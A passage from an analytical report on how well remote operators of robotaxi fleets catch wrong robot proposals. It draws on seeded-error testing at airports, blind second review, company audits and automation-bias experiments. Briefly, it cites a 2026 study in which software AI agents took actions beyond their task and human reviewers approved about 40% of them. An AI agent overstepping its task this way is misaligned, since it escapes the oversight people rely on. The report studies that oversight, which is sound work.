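1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*)/*e*².

Suppose operators catch 80% of wrong proposals and the company wants to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. It needs about 246 wrong proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, finding that many means establishing the right answer to about 246,000 live proposals. This makes it impractical to measure an individual operator's catch rate, since someone who handled 200 proposals a shift would need about 1,230 shifts, or roughly five years of work, to see enough errors.

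A company needs fewer wrong proposals to test whether an operator meets a minimum catch rate than to compare two screen designs. If an operator catches 59 wrong proposals out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that the operator's catch rate is above 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 80% to 90% between two designs, it would need about 200 wrong proposals for each design.

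A practical way to tell is to give operators some proposed actions that are known to be wrong, instead of waiting for errors to occur. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did this with software agents. The experimenters knew in advance which of the agent's actions overstepped its task, so they could count the misses exactly. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, a catch rate of about 60%, with a margin of error of at least 6 points. The experiment also recorded whether the actions the task required still went through, so blocking everything would not have counted as careful checking.

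In that experiment, participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, a much worse rate than the comparison group's. But they were asked only about actions that their rules had referred to them, so the experiment can't show that the rules made people less careful. Robots also choose which proposals to send to operators, so two fleets with equally good operators could report very different catch rates because one sends harder cases.

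### Seeded errors at airport security

A company can test whether operators catch errors by inserting deliberately wrong proposals, called seeded errors, among the real ones and blocking them from execution. Airports have the longest record with this method. Their screeners almost never see a bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether the item was a test.

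In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these seeded images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew that managers used the results to monitor them.

Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. When a score can send someone to remedial training, the recommended minimum is 0.8 and the ideal is above 0.9. In the final half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images per person, and no screener had seen that many.

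The test lost power because the screeners' average score rose towards 90%, which left less room for differences between them. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only a fraction of the pictures each year. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which the airport regularly sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the seeded images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the seeded images than of the real items. A seeded test can therefore rank people and track changes over time, but its catch rate probably overstates how often they find real items.

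The data also lacked a false rejection rate, so Buser and colleagues couldn't work out sensitivity. The system recorded only a total count of rejected ordinary bags, and many of those were rightly rejected because they contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. A robot company should find it easier to measure the false rejection rate, because it can also insert recorded proposals that it knows to be correct.

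Seeding makes it practical to collect enough errors to measure. If 2.9% of proposals were seeded errors, the operator with 200 proposals a shift would face 246 seeded errors in about 42 shifts, whereas real errors appear about once every five shifts.

Seeding wrong proposals would also change the behaviour it measures. In the model above, raising the share of wrong proposals from 0.1% to about 3% increases the best catch rate from 44% to 94% and the false rejection rate from 1.6% to 33%. Real operators may shift much less, especially if missing a test has little consequence for them. Airports want some of this effect because people overlook targets more often when they are rare. But the catch rate that a company measures with seeds holds only while the seeding continues, and the seeding causes extra delays for passengers.

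### Operators who recognise the test

Seeded errors measure ordinary vigilance only if operators can't tell them from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate images from an airport's system, and the screeners found about a third unrealistic. In some images, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

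Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger then measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They showed 600 of the images, with and without the threat, to 83 professional screeners. Items at odd angles were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. About one image in six had such a flaw. They estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This distortion is small, but the experiment took place away from the checkpoint and measured only flaws in the images. Screeners can also recognise a picture they have seen before.

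Tests meant to be secret may not stay secret. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its checkpoints by having local people carry prohibited items through them. According to *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, the agency grew suspicious because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. It hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners at most of them did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA officials thought the local tests had not stayed secret. The agency's image projection programme also had incomplete results. In fiscal year 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported none, and at some airports the software had been off for long periods while new X-ray machines were brought in.

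Crime laboratories have a similar problem, because analysts know when they are taking a standard proficiency test. *Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that these open tests are too easy and that analysts behave differently when they take them. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff therefore make up cases and submit them as real ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The center first studied how evidence reaches each section, so that the fake cases would arrive in the usual way. These cases test the whole process, including how staff receive the evidence and how the analyst judges it.

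### The danger of seeding a live system

On 19 April 2006, a seeded test image shut down the checkpoints at Atlanta's airport for two hours. A screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the software failed to respond, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. At least 120 flights were affected. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the words "This is a test" would normally have appeared after a short delay. Although the screener had responded correctly, staff searched the bags on the belt for a device that did not exist and then evacuated the airport.

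The Atlanta failure was a false alarm. With robots, the worse failure would be that an operator approves a seeded path and a vehicle follows it because the block did not work. Real requests also have to wait while the operator is busy with a fake one.

A fleet can avoid much of the danger by keeping vehicles out of the test. The airport software has to add a fake threat to the image of a real passenger's bag, but a robot company could send the operator a complete recorded request that no vehicle is waiting on. No vehicle would then act on an approval. This suits Waymo, whose agents receive each request without prior context. A recorded scene could look like any other to them if its weather, time of day and map matched those of live requests. A Zoox tactician who is also monitoring the fleet would be harder to fool. Operators also need to learn quickly that a scene was a test, before they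 call the police about it, and the system in Atlanta failed to tell them.

The choice of which errors to plant matters as much as their realism. Misread signals, stop arms and hand gestures are more useful than paths that run straight into a parked van. The blocked paths are easy to produce, but the vehicle is much better able to catch them itself. A single overall catch rate could hide the fact that an operator spots every blocked path but misses half of the errors involving school buses.

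### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the answer

A company can also measure errors in live work by giving a sample of requests to a second operator, who answers without knowing the first answer. Breast cancer screening, where two readers often examine each mammogram, offers evidence on whether this blinding matters. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a direct comparison in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and 75.5% when the second reader did. Blinding also raised false positive referrals from 2.2% to 2.6%.

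That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements. In follow-up studies with a third reader, blinded reading had a slightly lower recall rate than unblinded reading (2.2% against 2.3%), although the researchers did not test that difference directly.

For a robot fleet, the second reviewer should not see the first operator's answer, and ideally not the robot's preferred option either. The review can happen hours later, so it doesn't delay any vehicle. It also gives an estimate of the catch rate without finding every error. If the reviewer finds ten wrong proposals in a sample and the operator had rejected six of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%.

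Both people look at the same pictures, so if glare hid a stop arm from the operator, it will probably hide it from the reviewer too. An error that both miss is never counted, so the estimate is likely to be too high. A reviewer with more time and the vehicle's later recordings would find more errors, since a car that passes a bus films it from a few metres away.

Blind review also needs a large sample. At one error in 1,000 requests, reviewers would have to go through hundreds of thousands of them. They can review fewer by focusing on requests where errors are more likely, such as those where the vehicle delayed or rejected the answer, as long as they correct for this selection when they calculate the rate.

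### Replaying logged cases

A replay test gives operators old requests whose correct answers are now known, outside the live queue. It is safe and cheap, and a company can include as many wrong proposals as it likes. Every operator can also get the same cases, so comparing people or screen designs is much cleaner than in live work.

The results may overstate how well operators catch errors in live work, because operators know they are being tested and test sets usually contain far more errors than real traffic. The table above shows how much the difference in error rates alone could matter. An ideal operator who catches 99% of errors in a replay where one in ten proposals is wrong would catch 44% in live work where one in 1,000 is wrong, with no loss of skill. In the replay, that operator would also reject 58% of the correct proposals. A company that recorded only catches would miss this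 and conclude that its operators were nearly perfect.

Replay is a good measure of whether operators can tell a wrong proposal from a right one (*d′*), but a poor measure of whether they normally do. To measure usual behavior, a company needs seeded errors or blind review.

### Response times

Response time is the easiest measure to obtain, because every fleet already logs how long operators take to answer. It can prove that some checks were nominal. Nobody can watch a video clip and study a three-dimensional scene in half a second, so an approval given that fast can't be based on either.

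A slower answer is only weak evidence of a real check. An operator who takes eight seconds may have been distracted for five of them, while an experienced one may see in two seconds that a lane is clear. Variation in response times is more informative. An operator who takes about as long over a messy junction as over an empty street is probably not examining either closely, and the same is probably true of one who never rewinds the video on difficult requests. These patterns can help a company decide where to look first, but they don't measure how often operators catch bad proposals. They would also stop being useful if managers set a minimum response time, because operators could wait before clicking.

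### What the companies' audits can detect

The companies that answered Senator Markey all review their operators in some way, and Waymo gave the most detail. It measures agents by correctness and handling time, and team leads use a sample of events in monthly coaching sessions. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, agents must pass a certification test for each type of request and recertify every six months, and those who make a mistake are decertified immediately until they retrain.

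The letter doesn't explain how Waymo calculates the correctness score, so it is unclear whether the score could expose rubber-stamping. If it is the share of answers that were right, it could favor operators who approve everything. When one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, such an operator is correct 99.9% of the time. The ideal operator from the table, who catches 44% of the errors, is correct only 98.4% of the time because they also reject some correct proposals. The operator who approves everything would also have the better handling time. The score is more informative for questions where both answers are common, such as whether a car is occupied, because an operator who always gave the same answer would often be wrong.

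Decertification, by contrast, should encourage caution because a discovered mistake has serious consequences for the agent, but only to the extent that agents expect mistakes to be discovered.

Tesla draws cases at random and has trained leads judge whether the operator took the correct action. Operators with a knowledge gap come off active duty for coaching. The company also audits selected sessions every week. Random selection is a strength because it doesn't depend on something having gone wrong. But when wrong proposals are rare, a random sample contains few of them. If leads checked 50 cases a week for a year and one proposal in 1,000 was wrong, they would see two or three wrong proposals.

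May Mobility records its agents' screens, queries a database of their interactions, and has managers watch them at work. When a session could have gone better, the company builds a simulation of it for training. It doesn't keep the raw data streamed to the agent after a session ends, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what the agent could see. Live observation is weaker evidence, since people tend to work more carefully when a manager is watching.

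Zoox wrote that it regularly tests and audits its tacticians "to mitigate risk of human error". It didn't describe the tests, which could be anything from a quiz to deliberately planted errors. Motional counts successfully completed assistance sessions and measures how long they take to resolve, but a wrong approval on an empty street would also end in a successful session. Interiano wrote that Aurora's staff review recorded sessions to improve the product and internal policies, and investigate how user errors happened.

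So far, outside audits have not shown whether operators' checks are real. The TÜV SÜD audit of Waymo's programme included a visit of several days to a remote assistance centre, and checked training and daily practice against the industry's best practice. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its procedures, but Waymo's account of it mentions no measurement of how many wrong proposals agents catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists, which are cheap but may miss whether oversight works, with experiments that test whether people detect errors. Experiments cost more, and their results may not apply in other settings. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt.

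Waymo seems to have most of what such an experiment needs, since it already plays back recorded events in training and retests every agent twice a year. Suppose 70 agents, about the number on duty at any moment, each judged 30 wrong proposals among several hundred correct ones. The resulting 2,100 judgements of wrong proposals would be enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within about 2 points, provided the agents didn't all see the same 30 cases. The agents would know they were being tested, so the result would probably be higher than the catch rate in live work.

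## How often do people accept a wrong proposal from a machine, and why?

No company has published a test of how often its remote operators approve wrong proposals, so the best evidence comes from pilots, drone operators and students in simulators. When a flight-planning program suggested a poor route, four out of ten airline pilots accepted it. In another experiment, students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions from a monitoring aid, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

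Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction, as when a remote operator approves a wrong proposal. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a Zoox tactician watching the fleet overlooks a problem that the car has not reported.

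Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both errors depend heavily on how people divide their attention. They also concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Most of this fits the experiments closest to a remote operator's task, but the conclusion about training is too pessimistic.

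### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied the task closest to approving a robot's path. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to decide what an aircraft should do about bad weather ahead. The pilots all worked through the same four cases, but with different versions of a planning program.

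Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, while the program worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had all these tools, and the program also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program automatically suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so its route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A route further west was better. Of the ten pilots who automatically received the program's suggestion, four chose the poor route. So did three of the ten who could ask for a route, and one of the ten who had to sketch their own.

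These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as wide as four against one would occur about 30% of the time even if the program's design made no difference. Each pilot also saw only one bad suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often any individual would catch such errors.

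Stronger evidence that a suggestion changes how people think comes from a case in which the suggestion was reasonable. Thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and the program's route passed just north of them. Of the 20 pilots who had access to the program's routes, 18 chose this one, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of those ten stayed further north, leaving more room in case the forecast was wrong.

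Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to what the pilots had to look at. The sketchers had to zoom in to draw the next leg, which showed them where the route could turn close to the storm, and seeing this prompted them to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map and concluded that it was fine. They could have opened the closer view, but their task didn't require it.

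The suggestions also prevented mistakes. In another case, a northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could see the program's routes, 19 went north. Removing the suggestions would therefore have prevented some errors but caused others.

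*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, using three designs of a flight-planning tool. The computer's recommendation had a large effect if it came early in a person's own evaluation of the problem, because it influenced how they assessed the situation and which solution they preferred. A remote operator usually sees the robot's proposal or question at the very start of that evaluation.

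### Students who followed an unreliable aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that gave people more chances to make mistakes. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simple flight simulator. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times over about an hour.

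Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave no message about six real events, and it gave six other instructions that the map or gauges contradicted.

On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. The table compares the two groups' responses to the same events.

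| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not give the "about 6", which is the unaided group's total minus the other rows. Based on this figure, almost every student who had only the map and gauges probably got these events right.

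Despite the bias, students did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. But that comparison counts every mistake equally. If mistakes on those 12 events were twice as bad as the others, the aided students would have done worse than the unaided ones. For remote operators, accepting a wrong proposal is probably more than twice as bad as rejecting a correct one.

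The students were a weak check on the instructions. They caught about 35% of wrong instructions and failed to respond correctly to about 6% of the events with correct ones. The ratio (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) is therefore about 0.7 (a purely nominal check would give 1), so a student's agreement reduced the odds that an instruction was wrong by only about 30%.

The participants were students using a joystick with little at stake, so the 65% is not a forecast for professional operators. The aid was also wrong fairly often, in six of its 94 instructions. A robot whose proposals were wrong that often would probably not be in service.

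### Agreeing without knowing what will happen

A person can look carefully at a request and still approve something harmful because the request doesn't make clear what the machine will do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied this problem with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, which the automated systems acted on only with the pilot's consent.

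Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance made sense but the aircraft's automated systems were going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the systems would carry out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the systems did more than the pilots expected.

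Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the systems and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the systems would do. Even a pilot who distrusted the automation could have consented, because the dangerous part of the action wasn't visible when the pilot had to decide.

This applies most directly to yes/no questions about a scene, such as the one in the Austin school bus case. An operator who approves a path drawn on the road knows more about what the vehicle will do, but may still not know how fast it will go or whether it will wait for a gap in traffic.

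### Drones, search robots and software agents

Experiments with drones are closer to remote operation, since the operator is also away from the vehicle. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones using manual control, management by consent and management by exception. A decision aid gave advice that was correct either always or 95% of the time. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with the other two methods. This is some evidence that asking for approval can be worthwhile, but only some of the 12 participants saw wrong advice.

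Cummings and Mitchell (2006) gave operators different levels of automated support for supervising several drones that had to reach targets on schedule. Operators who managed by exception showed evidence of automation bias. Those who received explicit recommendations and could also negotiate delays made a different mistake, becoming fixated on improving the whole schedule. The recommendations had influenced these operators' goals as well as their choices.

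Operators of search robots, by contrast, have had good reason to be suspicious. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that competed in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The robots looked for objects such as helmets, drills and mannequins standing in for survivors. When a robot detected a possible object, it sent an image and a location, and the operator checked that the two matched before submitting a report.

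The detection software raised many false alarms because the team had set it to miss as little as possible. In the final, the team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, which left little room for careless approvals. The operator also learned immediately whether each report had scored. Robotaxi operators work under almost the opposite conditions. Most of what they approve is presumably right, approving has no immediate penalty, and they may never hear about a mistake.

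Robinson and colleagues also ran 16 outdoor missions, some with an operator and some with the robots on their own. Teams with an operator found more objects and covered more ground, although scores were comparable in routine conditions. These results reflect everything the operator did, such as sending robots to promising areas, so they don't show how many false detections the operator screened out.

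The closest recent experiment is the 2026 study of permissions for AI agents. People who reviewed a software agent's actions one by one let through about 40% of those that overstepped the task. The same share of Layton's pilots accepted the poor automatic suggestion. The match is probably a coincidence, since Layton's figure comes from ten pilots with one bad plan each and the 2026 figure comes from many small software actions.

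No published experiment appears to have measured what share of wrong proposals people catch when their job is to confirm proposals from a fleet of robots. The results above are good evidence that intelligent and experienced people often approve wrong proposals, but poor evidence about the exact rate, which depends on how common and visible the errors are and how long people have to look.

### Do people look less, or see the evidence and discount it?

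Automation bias could arise because people stop searching for evidence once the machine has offered an answer, or because they see evidence against the answer but give it too little weight. A company would need a different remedy for each. Clearer pictures won't help operators who don't look at them, and operators who are made to open the right camera may still explain away what they see.

There is direct evidence that people watch their instruments less closely when they have an automated aid. In Skitka's study, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events on which the aid gave no message, while students with it missed 2.44. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid must have changed how closely the students watched them.

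Skitka then tested whether people also discount evidence that is put in front of them. Seventy students imagined flying a plane that had just shaken with a loud bang. A computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges.

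Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and were about equally likely to follow either when the two were equally reliable. Averaged over all the versions, they showed no preference for the computer. Two further studies, about a car's warning system and a nuclear reactor, also found no overall preference. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, not because they had checked and disbelieved them.

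This is reasonable evidence, but the written problems removed most of what makes checking hard. The students were told plainly that the gauges disagreed with the computer, were given exact reliabilities, and had nothing else to do. An operator looking at a blurred image of a bus has to decide whether there is any disagreement. The average also hid differences between people. In the aircraft study, responses clustered in two groups, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges, so many operators in a fleet could be biased even if they were unbiased on average.

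People's later accounts of what they looked at are unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When describing their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A remote operator who approved a wrong path might sincerely report having checked the crossing even if they hadn't. Logs of which cameras the operator opened, or recordings of eye movements, would be better evidence.

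### The first plan as the default

Looking less can't explain everything Layton's pilots did. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots given an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched routes and three of the ten who could ask for a route. Four of the pilots given the suggestion still accepted a bad plan.

Several of them made the same mistake. They saw the suggested eastern route first, then sketched the better western one or had the program find it. They rejected the western route because the program predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They noticed no other plausible option, so they accepted the suggestion without considering how close the eastern route would come to the storms if the forecast was slightly wrong.

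This fits what psychologists call anchoring, in which the first option people see has too much influence on how they judge the rest. The suggestion became the default, and one fault was enough to rule out the alternative. One pilot compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather information, then rejected the western route because of turbulence and accepted the suggestion. In the debriefing, that pilot preferred the western route.

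The way people plan can also lead them to a poor choice, even when no computer has recommended anything. The one sketcher who chose the poor route built it leg by leg, each time picking the next point that looked furthest from a storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. In the debriefing, this pilot also thought the western route was clearly better.

A remote operator who receives a single proposed path is probably even more likely to accept it than these pilots were, because the pilots could generate an alternative plan with a few clicks and had no traffic waiting behind them.

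### Could the reliance be reasonable?

A person who follows a usually correct machine will sometimes accept a wrong proposal, and that doesn't prove that the person was biased. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a version of this point in 2000 about "complacency", the term for too little monitoring of automation. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

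The same is true of approval, since the signal detection model showed that a low catch rate can be the best an operator can do when wrong proposals are rare.

This defence works less well for Skitka's students. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. They could have checked by glancing at a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen. Any effort they may have saved by not checking didn't show up in the results, since with the aid they neither steered significantly better in the joystick task nor found the work easier.

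The students' attitudes suggest another explanation. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). These are large correlations for a study of about 40 people, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the task, and some may have described their attitudes to fit how much they realised they had relied on the aid.

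The explanations are hard to separate because people can have good reasons, bad reasons or both for checking less. This is one reason to be wary of "over-reliance" as an explanation. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term may reflect a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support. It implies that the person is at fault, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. Layton and colleagues call such labels "rather shallow" because they don't help a designer decide what to change.

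Both criticisms apply to the vocabulary in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, although the review treats attention as a mechanism and doesn't simply blame the operator. Olson and Sarter's pilots fit this explanation least well, because a pilot who can't tell what the automation is about to do may be paying plenty of attention.

### When people reject good advice

People also refuse correct advice from machines. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive the same mistakes more easily in a person. An operator who has just watched a robot make a mistake may judge its next few proposals too harshly.

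Skitka's reactor study shows that people can also ignore reliability because of what the advice asks them to do. Students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed. For half of them the computer called for the shutdown, and for the other half the gauges did. The design balanced the reliability of the two sources, so if only reliability had mattered, about half of the students' choices would have favoured shutting down. Instead, about 68% of them did. The preference was stronger when failing to act could have released radioactivity.

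In the version about a car, the students tended to pull over when the neighbourhood was safe, even when the more reliable source reported no problem. When the neighbourhood was dangerous, they had no clear preference. In both studies they seem to have avoided whichever risk was easiest to picture.

An operator's decisions probably depend on similar considerations. Refusing a doubtful proposal feels prudent when the vehicle is waiting safely at the side of a quiet street, but the same proposal may look acceptable when the vehicle is blocking an ambulance. This is partly sensible, because delay can do harm, but it also means that the share of wrong proposals an operator catches can change with the traffic, even if the operator and the robot stay the same.

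Operators can have good reasons to reject good advice. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, Layton's program recommended passing north of a thunderstorm, and ten of the 30 pilots went south instead. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but it avoided the risk that the storm would grow as it moved northeast. Experts could defend either choice. A company that scored its operators on such cases would first need to decide whether refusing the robot's plan counted as an error.

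### Training, warnings and a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. All had the monitoring aid, which again gave six wrong instructions. Overall, they followed an average of 3.25 of these, or 54%.

What the students heard beforehand made a difference.

| Instructions before the task | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
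|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, plus an explanation of automation bias and the errors it causes | 2.59 (43%) |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Neither telling students that they must check nor showing a reminder to "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid had a statistically reliable effect. The training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because students who had no message to check still had to remember to look.

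Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article that appears to describe this experiment. The best-trained students still followed two in every five wrong instructions, so Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But a fleet that handles thousands of requests would benefit from preventing a third of such errors. The students did the task straight after the training, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last for a month of ordinary shifts.

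Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, although both members had the job of watching the screen. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. People tend to put in less effort in a group, and each student may have assumed that the other was checking.

Skitka's pairs saw the same screen at the same time, with the same instruction from the aid. Blinded second readers in mammography work independently, so the evidence for them doesn't contradict Skitka's result. A supervisor who looks over an operator's shoulder at the robot's proposal is closer to Skitka's pairs.

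The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact and didn't create the feeling of accountability, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more.

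The pilots' experience casts some doubt on relying on penalties in fleets. Waymo decertifies agents who make a mistake, which is accountability imposed from outside. This may work better than the pilots' experience suggests, because losing certification is more serious than a poor result in an experiment. Companies do have reason to explain automation bias to new operators with examples from their own fleet, since that is cheap and the closest experiment found a benefit.

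### What is different for a remote operator

People in the experiments had an advantage that remote operators lack. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they could find the evidence against a wrong instruction whenever they looked. A remote operator has to rely on the same cameras and sensors that the robot used to make its proposal. If rain on the lens hides a stop arm from the software, the operator may not see it either.

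A remote operator's judgement is partly independent of the software's, since a person can recognise a school bus in a poor picture that confuses the software. But this is true only if the operator looks at the video itself. An operator who relies on the three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected is checking the software against its own output.

Remote operators also can't feel the scene. A driver can hear a siren, sense ice under the tyres and notice that the people on the kerb look nervous. A remote operator may not have sound, and has to infer speed and distance from a flat image. The imagined pilots in Skitka's written problem at least had a bang and the smell of smoke to confirm that something was wrong. Layton's pilots worked at a desk too, but their forecast and weather maps at several altitudes gave them most of the information they needed.

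These studies also differ from remote operation in time and context. Layton's session lasted three hours, half of it training, so the pilots could spend about 20 minutes on a case. Waymo's agents answer within seconds, without knowing the original route or how the car has behaved in the past ten minutes. Olson and Sarter's pilots did worst under time pressure, even though they had been flying the aircraft themselves.

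Some differences favour the remote operator. Students in the simulator had to keep steering while they decided, whereas a Waymo agent handles one request at a time. Operators also get practice from seeing hundreds of similar scenes. A car that stops to ask is usually safer than an aircraft approaching a storm, so refusing is easier. The vehicle can also reject a wrong answer about an obstacle, though it is much less able to do so with signals.

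Practice may protect people less than expected. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. With only 30 pilots, they could easily have missed a modest link, but even pilots with thousands of flying hours accepted wrong proposals.

Operators who often hear the companies insist that the vehicle remains in control may feel that it will deal with any mistake, and so could accept more wrong proposals. Among Skitka's students, those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made the most errors. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of remote operators, but a company could do so by giving operators different explanations of their role and comparing how often they accept deliberately wrong proposals.

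Finally, the robot determines which question the operator answers. Pilots who received a route from the program judged whether it was acceptable, while those who sketched their own had to work out where the aircraft should go. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is even narrower. It directs the agent's attention to the lights and leaves out the children on the kerb, the cars that have just passed, and that the Waymo will move if the answer is "No". An agent could answer it carefully and still never consider whether the car should go.

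## Does a long run of correct proposals wear out attention?

It probably does, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an operator whose robot is seldom wrong is affected even when rested and trying hard. People also look less closely at a request when they have already answered many like it, which is called approval fatigue. Breaks or fewer needless questions might relieve approval fatigue, but they don't change how often the robot is wrong.

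A long run of correct proposals produces both effects at once, and few experiments separate them.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known experiment on how the rarity of targets affects visual search. People searched images in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

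Part of this rise may come from hasty button presses rather than failures to see. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" 50 times in a row may start pressing it too soon, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation in some circumstances. In one follow-up experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. A remote operator could do the same only if the robot waited a moment before acting.

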